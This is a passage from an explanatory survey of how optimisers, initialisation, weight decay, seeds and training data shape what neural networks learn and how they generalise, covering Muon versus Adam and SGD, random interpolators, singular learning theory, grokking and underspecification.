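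In another test, the researchers stacked an MNIST digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, while the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Muon was consistently more accurate than SGD on the worst-performing combination of digit and photograph. Adam improved more slowly than Muon at first but reached a similar accuracy. Muon also did better than SGD when the researchers fine-tuned existing models on two standard tests of spurious features. Adam did better than Muon on one of these tests, in which the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another.

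### Corrupted inputs and new tasks

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared the optimisers on standard networks. They tuned each optimiser separately and gave each the same amount of training. They tested the networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images, on text with typing errors, and on new tasks. The table shows some of their results. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, ViT-S is a vision transformer, and perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text.

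| Test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, damaged images (accuracy) | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, damaged images (accuracy) | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-18, recognising car models (accuracy) | 52.5% | 49.2% | 53.0% |
| ViT-S, recognising car models (accuracy) | 40.4% | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-2, text with typing errors (perplexity) | not trained | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned to follow instructions (perplexity) | not trained | 16.3 | 15.1 |

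Muon came first in every row, but its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 was small. SGD beat Adam on the convolutional network but lost to it on the transformer, so the ranking of optimisers also depends on the architecture.

The researchers compared the optimisers after the same amount of training rather than at the same loss. Muon usually trains faster, so part of its lead may come from having learned more by that point. The experiments can't distinguish this from the effect of finding a different kind of solution.

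A theoretical comparison of Muon, Adam and gradient descent at equal loss uses a linear classifier whose classes fall into groups, such as breeds within the group "dog". Each input has one feature shared by its group and another unique to its class. With eight classes per group and equally strong features, Muon makes the part of the output that separates groups three times as strong as the part that separates classes within a group. For Adam the ratio is nine, and gradient descent also starts at nine. A smaller ratio gives a larger average margin at the same loss. In the limit of many groups and classes, Muon's average margin is therefore larger than Adam's at every loss, and larger than gradient descent's until the loss becomes extremely small.

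### Do the results conflict?

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. In the earlier example with two components of strength 4 and 1, suppose the stronger one is the feature that matters and the weaker one is spurious. Gradient descent learns nearly all of the feature that matters before it has learned much of the spurious one, while spectral descent learns both at the same speed, so gradient descent does better if training stops early. If the spurious feature is the stronger one, gradient descent learns it first, and spectral descent does better.

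SGD does well with a faint pixel because it is a weak spurious feature, while Muon does well with bright pixels and the colours of digits because they are strong ones. The routing task and the model with groups of classes differ in a similar way. A network does better at routing by using what its examples have in common, but telling breeds of dog apart requires the smaller features that separate them.

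The order of learning explains less about the choice between Adam and Muon, which is more relevant to language models. Unlike gradient descent, neither learns components in sequence. Dragutinović and colleagues note that sign descent and spectral descent follow the same path on a diagonal linear network.

To choose an optimiser on this basis, an engineer would need to know whether the spurious feature is stronger than the one that matters. An engineer who knows this may have a more direct remedy. Vasudeva and colleagues found that giving rare groups more weight in the loss made learning more balanced than Muon did, but this requires knowing which groups are rare, which Muon does not.

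### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should design optimisers to produce particular kinds of solution, even if training takes longer. Most work on optimisers aims to make training faster, which is enough for problems with a single solution but not for neural networks.

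Pascanu and colleagues give sparsity as an example. An existing method makes networks sparse by rewriting each weight as a power of another number, which slows the growth of small weights. They point out that an optimiser can have the same effect without rewriting the model if it multiplies each weight's step by a power of that weight's current size. In the running example, suppose both weights start at 0.001 and each weight's step is multiplied by its current size. With very small steps, training ends at about (0.05, 2.48), close to the sparse solution (0, 2.5) that the diagonal network approaches when its starting weights are small.

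Their other example concerns forgetting. They trained small networks on pairs of MNIST digits in turn, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the final network did well only on the last pair. With Shampoo, an optimiser related to Muon, the final network kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs. In an experiment with three scrambled versions of MNIST, Shampoo again led to less forgetting than SGD or AdamW, and the network's hidden representations had a lower effective rank.

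That last result shows that it is still hard to predict a solution's properties from the optimiser. Shampoo also reduces to spectral descent if it keeps no record of past gradients, yet Ruan and colleagues found that Muon produced a higher effective rank than Adam or SGD. The networks and tasks were different, and Shampoo's record of past gradients may matter too. No particular rank is always desirable either, since low rank accompanied generalisation in the routing task and high rank accompanied better transfer to new tasks.

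Pascanu and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that rewriting the model can achieve whatever a new optimiser can. They accept this, but reply that some biases may be easier to build into an optimiser, and that engineers who fine-tune an existing model can change its optimiser but not its architecture. The second is that networks should learn useful structure from data instead of having researchers build it in. They reply that every training method has some bias, so it is better to understand and choose that bias.

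They offer their examples as illustrations, and their own experiments use small networks trained on MNIST. The case still lacks evidence from a large model that an optimiser designed to produce a chosen property does so reliably, without an unacceptable loss of speed or accuracy. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their language experiments because it does not train GPT-style models effectively, and Dragutinović and colleagues say that instabilities have so far prevented large-scale training with it. Developers of large language models therefore can't simply switch to SGD to get the order of learning seen in the small experiments.

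## Does the preference for simple functions come from the architecture or from training?

The experiments comparing SGD with Muon show that an optimiser can strengthen or weaken a network's preference for simple functions, but they don't show how much of that preference existed before training. Some researchers argue that most of it comes from the architecture, because weights drawn at random would usually produce a simple function if they fitted the training data.

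A learner with no preference among the functions that fit its training data can do no better than chance on new inputs, so a network that generalises must get a preference from somewhere. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose the training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits the same data and gives f(0) = 9.

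### Four measures of simplicity

Researchers who say that networks prefer simple functions may have any of these in mind:

- low frequency: the output changes slowly as the input changes;
- short description: a short program or formula specifies the function;
- few neurons: a small network can compute it;
- low rank: the matrix involved is a sum of only a few patterns.

These measures can disagree. A wave that rises and falls a thousand times between 0 and 1 has a short formula but a high frequency. The 100-by-100 identity matrix takes one line to describe but has the highest possible rank. A single neuron with a thousand random weights is a tiny network but has a long description.

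Description length also depends on the language used. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of preferences can count as a preference for short descriptions if the language gives the preferred functions the shortest descriptions. Claims that training favours simple functions, or simple goals, therefore mean little until someone specifies how simplicity is measured.

The preference for low frequencies is called spectral bias. During training, networks usually fit the slowly varying parts of a function first and the fine detail later. For example, a network learning to reproduce a photograph produces a blurred version before a sharp one.

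In the lazy regime, the preference for simple functions can be explained by how quickly training fits each component of the target. Under gradient flow on squared error, the error in a component shrinks like e^(−κt), where κ is the neural tangent kernel's eigenvalue for that component. Smooth kernels have larger eigenvalues for low-frequency components than for high-frequency ones. If κ is 1 for a low-frequency component and 0.01 for a high-frequency one, then at time 5 only 0.7% of the low-frequency error remains, compared with 95% of the high-frequency error. Stopping then would leave out most of the high-frequency noise, but also most of any real detail at that frequency.

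Spectral bias depends on both the architecture and training, so it doesn't settle which of them the preference for simple functions comes from. The architecture and starting weights determine κ, and under gradient descent the differences in κ determine what the network learns first.

### Functions computed by random weights

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function is fully described by a list of 128 zeros and ones, one for each possible input, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers measured a function's complexity, K, by how well a compression algorithm could shorten its list.

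Valle-Pérez and colleagues had earlier found that the probability of a random network computing a given function falls with the function's complexity K, roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The two trends nearly cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If every function were equally likely, almost every random network would compute a complex one.

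That earlier work could not show that this bias caused good generalisation, because nobody had a way to weaken it. Mingard and colleagues found a way to do so in networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. Drawing the random weights from a wider distribution makes complex functions more common. With a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that a random draw usually produced one of them.

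The researchers then trained both kinds of network with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted those inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made far more errors, so training did not compensate for the weaker bias. When the function was very complex, both kinds did poorly. Larger starting weights also reduced accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

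They could also predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be without simulating any training. The prediction multiplies the probability of drawing each level of complexity by the chance that a function at that level fits the data. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for instance, fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. The results matched the trained networks closely. A 2021 study by Mingard and others had already found that, to a first approximation, SGD reaches each function about as often as random sampling does. (The final version of the 2023 paper appeared in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*.)

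However, this experiment changes two things at once, because the wider distribution also gives SGD larger starting weights, which can push training into the lazy regime. Mingard and colleagues aim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one well-tuned network generalises better than another, which is what an engineer choosing hyperparameters needs to know.

### Guess and check

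A more direct test removes gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew complete sets of weights at random until one classified every training example correctly. This procedure is called guess and check, and the network it finds is a random interpolator. With few training examples, both this network and one found by a search method that changes the weights without using gradients had test accuracy comparable to that of a network trained with SGD.

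Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets. A function that labels at random fits 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples once in about four billion.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and found that the original starting weights had lowered SGD's accuracy. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7, using 16 examples. When each starting weight was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, while guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

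The large starting weights produced large outputs, so the loss and its gradient were already tiny once the network classified every example correctly. SGD then almost stopped, leaving small margins. Guess and check avoids this problem because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class a ReLU network chooses. The scale therefore affected only the training, whereas the tanh experiment could not rule out other effects.

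Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training data, yet SGD improved almost all of them on new digits.

Guessing between two digits gives an error of about 50%. Random interpolators had an error of 17%, and well-tuned SGD had an error of under 4%. On this task, the architecture accounted for most of the improvement over guessing, but SGD removed more than three quarters of the remaining error.

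Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width made almost no difference to random interpolators. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that width improved random interpolators too, comparing networks at equal loss after adjusting for the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein showed that this adjustment depends on width. When they adjusted instead for how quickly the output changes with the input, the trend reversed.

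Adding layers made random interpolators generalise worse, and networks trained with SGD generalised either the same or worse. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture but don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most a few dozen examples.

### A case where gradient descent is provably better

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random interpolators can fail where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. As in matrix completion, the model represents the matrix as a product of several others.

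As the factors get wider, the entries of a random product become more like independent draws from a bell curve. In the limit, knowing some combinations of the entries reveals nothing about the rest. Guess and check keeps only the products that match the measurements, so in this limit its matrices are no more accurate on the unmeasured combinations than products drawn without the data. By contrast, gradient descent from very small starting weights provably recovers the matrix at any width, at least with two linear layers and suitable measurements.

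Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices together makes the largest singular value grow relative to the others. If the ratio of the largest to the second largest doubles at each layer, it reaches about 1,000 after ten layers. A deep random product is therefore close to rank 1. If the true matrix also has rank 1, guess and check becomes reliable as depth increases. The proof requires linear layers and rescales the product to a fixed size.

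| Change | Peleg and Hein: SGD | Peleg and Hein: random interpolators | Alexander and colleagues: gradient descent | Alexander and colleagues: random interpolators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Better | Almost unchanged | Good throughout | Worse, falling to chance |
| More depth | Unchanged or worse | Worse | Good throughout | Better |

The results on depth differ because the studies used different tasks. Depth favours low rank in a product of matrices, and Alexander and colleagues chose a low-rank target. Peleg and Hein's deeper image networks were less likely to fit the labels by chance, which suggests that their random functions matched the task less well. The results on width agree on the main point, that extra width gives gradient descent an advantage over random sampling. The width theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, but experiments with leaky ReLU, a similar activation function,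 showed the same decline.

### Why random interpolators can generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that random interpolators (networks with randomly drawn weights that fit the training data perfectly) generalise well if a much smaller "teacher" network could have produced the labels.

1. Let p be the probability that a random large network computes the same function as the teacher. The teacher's function fits any training set, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average.
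2. The procedure therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p functions, all drawn without reference to the training data.
3. A function with an error rate above ε fits n examples with probability below e^(−εn). The chance that any such function on the list fits is at most about e^(−εn)/p, which is tiny once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

We still need to show that p is not too small. Suppose a two-layer network has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the teacher has only 5 hidden neurons, and each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. The large network computes the same function as the teacher if 5 of its neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the teacher's 5, and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. That fixes 500 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones. The other 99,500 weights can take any value, because they feed neurons that have no effect on the output.

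So p is at least 16^(−1500), and about 42,000 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. A bound that counted all 101,000 weights would require 2.8 million examples. Functions that small networks can compute are common in the random draw, even though it isn't explicitly weighted towards them, because so many settings of the large network's weights compute the same such function.

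It is unknown whether real data have such a teacher. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that a useful bound would need a teacher with about 159,000 weights and layers a twentieth of the usual width. Existing training methods might not find this teacher even if it exists.

The main proof relies on weights that take a limited set of values, because if weights vary continuously, the chance of matching a teacher exactly is zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this problem for ReLU networks of any depth by counting approximate copies of the teacher. Each copied weight can vary within a small interval around the teacher's value, and strongly negative biases switch off the extra neurons, so their outgoing weights can take any value.

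If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a network of width W and depth D chosen at random from those that fit all n training examples has an error of order wdWD/n. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the larger network has more than 9 million weights.

300,000 examples may not be enough, because the full bound also contains a logarithmic factor and a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. For a single input between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, the numerator is up to about 6.5 million before multiplying by that constant. The formula is more useful for showing how the bound grows. Doubling W doubles the bound but roughly quadruples the number of weights.

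The theorem assumes that:

- the labels contain no noise;
- the small network comes within half the tolerance of the right answer on every possible input;
- the inputs are bounded independent draws from one source;
- the random weights are uniform within fixed limits, apart from having to fit the training data.

"Error" here means the chance that the output for a new input from the same distribution is wrong by more than the tolerance, so the theorem guarantees nothing about inputs from other distributions.

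Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets in which an adversary has corrupted m labels. The error is of order W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupt, the bound contains that share multiplied by W. At a width of 1,000, even one corrupt label in a thousand makes the bound too weak to be useful.

These bounds are compatible with the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved, because for a fixed amount of data the bounds get worse as the large network gets wider, and eventually they guarantee nothing.

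### Singular learning theory

Guess and check is a form of Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and multiplies it by the probability those weights give to the data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that Bayesian comparison of models automatically penalises complexity. Singular learning theory describes this penalty for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights have the same loss.

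In a talk, Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explained the trade-off at its centre. Take a region of weights whose lowest average loss on n examples is L. Bayesian inference favours the region with the smallest free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ ln n.

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold gets stricter. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the region's minimum shrinks like ε^λ. For example, if the loss near the minimum is w², the weights with loss at most ε span a length of 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first length tenfold but the second only about threefold.

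The formula follows from the Bayesian weighting. Each setting of the weights counts in proportion to e^(−n × loss), so settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute little to the total. The remaining volume is about (1/n)^λ, which equals e^(−λ ln n). Multiplying this by e^(−nL) gives the region a total probability proportional to e^(−(nL + λ ln n)).

Suppose one solution is more accurate, with L = 0.010 and λ = 50, and another is simpler, with L = 0.012 and λ = 10.

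| Examples n | Free energy, accurate solution | Free energy, simple solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 212 | Simple |
| 200,000 | 2,610 | 2,522 | Simple |
| 250,000 | 3,121 | 3,124 | Nearly equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,138 | Accurate |

The simpler solution is more probable until n reaches about 250,000. The switch between solutions is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 200,000 examples, the simpler solution is still about e^88 times more probable.

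Unlike sharpness, λ does not depend on how the weights express the function. In the earlier example f(x) = abx, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) differ greatly in sharpness, but λ is ½ at both.

The formula describes Bayesian sampling, which weighs every region by its volume. An SGD run follows a single path from a single starting point, and it can stay in a region because it arrived there first. Hoogland says that researchers use Bayesian learning as an idealised model of SGD and then test its predictions on networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein's experiment shows that the two can perform very differently. On their 16 digits, guess and check, which samples from a Bayesian distribution, made more than four times as many errors as SGD.

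### When the simple function is the wrong one

A preference for simple functions helps when the true function is simple. But in the experiments on seven-bit functions, the networks with the stronger bias usually learned a function simpler than the true one. Mingard and colleagues cite *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) for the point that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find.

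A preference for simple functions is most harmful when a spurious feature offers a simple rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems probably rely on superficial features that work in the training setting, and even on held-out test data, but fail elsewhere. In the pneumonia study, for example, identifying the hospital was an easy way to predict the label without learning what diseased lungs look like.

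The free energy formula shows when more data can correct this kind of mistake. In the table, the accurate solution eventually had the lower free energy because its loss was lower. If the spurious feature instead predicts every training label perfectly, so that both solutions have a loss of 0.010, their free energies differ only by 40 ln n. This difference favours the simple rule and grows with more data of the same kind. If the training data include enough cases in which the spurious feature gives the wrong answer, the simple rule has a higher loss and eventually a higher free energy.

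The same paper proposes checking a dataset for shortcuts by first training a network that is too small to solve the real problem. If the small network does well, the data probably contain a shortcut. This test depends on knowing that the real problem is hard. If a small network does well on an unfamiliar task, an engineer can't tell from its score alone whether it found a shortcut or the task was easy.

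## How far can hyperparameters alone steer generalisation?

Researchers study how a hyperparameter affects the rule a network learns by varying it while keeping the data and architecture fixed, then testing the network on inputs for which the possible rules give different outputs. Many of these experiments concern grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later.

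### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. Modulo 97, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate only by training on the equations. Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 equations and tested it on the other half.

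Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly changed for the first 100,000 steps and took almost a million to reach the same level. This run used Adam without weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin.

Training and validation accuracy rose together with larger training sets, but the delay between them grew quickly as the sets shrank. On a table of ways to rearrange five objects, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the median time five to eight times as long.

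With weight decay, the network needed less than half as many examples to generalise as it did with most of the other changes the researchers tried. It also generalised only when the step size was within a range spanning about a factor of ten.

### Weight decay and the length of the delay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay by the size of the weights. In their account, solutions that generalise lie near a particular weight norm, while many memorising solutions have larger norms. A network that starts with large weights soon reaches a memorising solution. The gradient there is almost zero, so weight decay is the main thing still moving the weights. With decay strength γ, the norm shrinks from its starting value w0 as w0e^(−γt), and it reaches the generalising value wc at time

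t = ln(w0/wc)/γ.

They tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. In this test, wc was close to the norm of the weights at standard initialisation.

| Starting weights | Weight decay γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard size | 0, 0.03 or 1 | Generalises quickly |
| Twice the standard size | 0 | Does not generalise |
| Twice the standard size | 0.03 | Generalises late |
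| Twice the standard size | 1 | Generalises sooner |

For the larger starting weights, the formula gives a wait of 0.69 when γ = 1 and 23 when γ = 0.03, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. In the experiment, the number of steps needed to generalise was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts. The number needed to fit the training data did not depend on γ.

Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on ordinary data by training a network on 1,000 film reviews, starting from weights six times the standard size. The network fitted the reviews within about 100 steps but only began to generalise at around 1,000. With standard starting weights there was no such delay. The researchers almost removed grokking on an addition task by holding the weights at a small norm. On their account, engineers rarely see grokking because standard starting weights are already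 small enough for most tasks.

### A switch between two biases

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the change from one solution to the other can be abrupt when the starting weights are a large multiple α of some fixed size and the weight decay λ is small.

1. In a homogeneous network, large weights magnify the output so much that a very slight turn of the weight vector is enough to fit the data, so training is lazy.
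2. Meanwhile weight decay shrinks the weights to about αe^(−λt) times the fixed size.
3. When this factor reaches 1, at time (ln α)/λ, a slight turn no longer suffices and the network's features have to change.

Until shortly before that time, the network gives the lazy solution. Shortly after it, the weights are close to a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem or, in regression, of the minimum-norm fitting problem. Raising α from 10 to 100 doubles the time before this switch, as does halving λ. The proof assumes a smooth homogeneous network whose output starts at zero, trained with infinitely small steps.

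An ordinary ReLU network behaved similarly on addition modulo 97, with a weight decay of 0.0001. By a million steps it had fitted every training example, but its test accuracy was still close to chance. By about ten million, test accuracy had jumped to 100%. Multiplying the starting weights by up to 100 delayed the jump. Stronger weight decay made it happen sooner, unless the decay was so strong that the network stopped fitting the training data. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

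In matrix completion, the early solution fills every missing entry with zero, and the late one has low rank. Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 5% of the entries known. Gradient descent fitted those entries in about ten steps, but the error on the missing ones fell sharply only after about a million steps.

### Grokking without weight decay

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports a network that grokked modular addition while its weight norm was rising, a case the weight-norm explanation does not cover. The network was trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay.

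They argue that the delay comes from a lazy start, which can be produced by large starting weights or by multiplying the network's output by a large constant. They left the starting weights alone in Liu and colleagues' imitation task and changed only this constant, which was enough to remove or lengthen the delay. The same change worked on MNIST digits and on a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW. On a regression task, very large constants also led to a poor final solution, because the network never left the lazy regime.

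A lazy start leads to grokking only if the initial features are poorly suited to the task and the amount of data is moderate. With too little data the network never generalises, and with plenty it generalises straight away. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the network and inputs the same and changed the labels. When the labels matched the strongest component of the initial neural tangent kernel, the network generalised without delay. When they matched the 70th strongest, it grokked, and when they matched the 100th, it never generalised.

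Later work mostly builds on this picture. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to a badly chosen starting scale, which smaller starting weights or larger target values can correct. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses it as two stages, in which the network quickly approaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly among exact fits to the training data. In this analysis, weight decay starts or speeds up the second stage.

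Researchers still disagree about the weight norm, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal role as unclear. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) cites a recent proof by Truong and colleagues that, in training with weight decay, the delay is on the order of the logarithm of the ratio of the memorising solution's squared norm to the generalising solution's, divided by the rate at which decay shrinks the weights. Liu and colleagues' estimate has the same form. The norm therefore seems a good guide to the delay when weight decay is on, but Kumar and colleagues' counterexample shows that it cannot be the whole explanation.

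### When the later solution is worse

The solution reached after the switch is not guaranteed to be better than the one before it. Lyu and colleagues showed this with two datasets and a diagonal linear network, whose coefficients are u_i² − v_i². The network finds the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin before the switch, then tends towards the one with the largest ℓ1 margin, which favours rules that use few inputs.

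In the first dataset, only 3 of 100,000 inputs determined the label. The network fitted the 256 training examples quickly but reached 100% test accuracy only after the switch. In the second dataset, the labels came from a classifier with a large Euclidean margin. Here the network reached 100% test accuracy early, but longer training reduced its accuracy to nearly 50%, which is chance. The researchers call this misgrokking. An engineer can use the starting scale and weight decay to set when the switch happens, but whether to train past it depends on the rule that determines the labels.

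Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also generalise before they memorise, so the length of training can determine whether they produce new images or copies. A model that completely minimised its training loss would produce near-copies of its training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, cite two studies in which the number of training steps before copying began grew in proportion to the number of training images. Training runs on large datasets therefore stop long before that point. In their own experiments, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, copying began later with larger datasets and earlier with larger models.

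### The same settings, a hundred times

If hyperparameters determined the learned rule, repeated runs with the same settings would learn the same one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this on BERT, an early language model that is tiny by 2026 standards. They fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Every copy began with the same pretrained weights, and the copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

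On ordinary test pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "The doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on pairs where this shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50%.

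| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| A prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| A relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| A passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Some copies followed the shortcut on every swapped pair, while others resisted it on most of them. In the passive row, however, all 100 copies failed, so trying more seeds would not have helped.

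*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the same 100 copies. The copies that relied on the shortcut and those that used syntax lay in separate low-loss regions of weight space. This suggests that the two groups differ by more than how far they had trained along a common path.

Ordinary scores may not reliably identify the good copies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports results from 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT-base on a task of recognising paraphrases. Test error varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but most of that was noise from the limited test set. With unlimited test data, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points. The best 15% of seeds on validation data beat the average on test data by only 0.09 points. For BERT-large, the two standard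 deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation came from real differences in quality between seeds.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data, as with their 50 image classifiers. Choices that seem unimportant then determine which model it returns. These include the seed, as well as the initialisation schemes and step size schedules that engineers pick to make training run smoothly. Hyperparameters can thus change a model's out-of-distribution behaviour without anyone intending it.

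As a remedy, they propose the stress test, an evaluation aimed at one specific behaviour. It can compare performance across subgroups, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one feature of an input and check whether the output responds as it should. They found that arbitrary choices also affected stress test results in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They also note that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy, since many models score equally well on that measure. But an engineer can only use a stress test to identify models that behave well, not to work out which setting would produce more of them.

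### Changing the data instead

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the hyperparameters fixed and varied the data. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For instance, "The dog can chase the cat that will run" becomes "Can the dog chase the cat that will run?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule, which English follows, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

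For "The dog that will run can chase the cat", the linear rule produces "Will the dog that run can chase the cat?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Can the dog that will run chase the cat?" The training questions never included a case where the two rules give different results.

Besides questions, the training set could contain statements that the model only had to copy. Qin and colleagues varied these statements, kept the questions the same, and trained 50 seeds on each version. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions. When there were no statements to copy, or only ones with an extra clause at the end, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement had a clause in the middle, as in "The dog that will run can chase the cat", the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

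A model learns nothing directly about forming questions from copying statements. The researchers argue that it can learn indirectly from statements with a clause in the middle, which separates the subject from its verb by a varying number of words. To predict these statements well, the model has to keep track of their structure, which it can then use to form questions.

Mixing clause positions gave less predictable results. When 10% of the copied statements had the clause at the end and the rest had it in the middle, the runs that settled finished near either 100% or 0% on the disputed questions, depending on the seed. Other runs kept swinging between the rules, so the outcome also depended on when training stopped.

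The variety of the copied statements also mattered. When the statements had clauses in the middle but fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures, models handled the structures they had seen and failed on others. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, training reliably produced the hierarchical rule. The data therefore determined both which rule the models tended to learn and how much the seed mattered. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 72 words, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to real text.

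### Changing the odds

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of success changes with model and data size. They trained transformers on addition problems of length up to 35, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them at length 40. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer sums and one of models that had not. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at a certain size, and so did the scores of some individual seeds.

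They also tested Qwen2.5, a family of language models released in 2024. Training many such models from scratch would cost too much, so they made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, and continued training. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Share of MMLU in the data | Scores of the 80 copies |
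|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion weights | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion weights | Over 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion weights | 10% | All around 25% or above |

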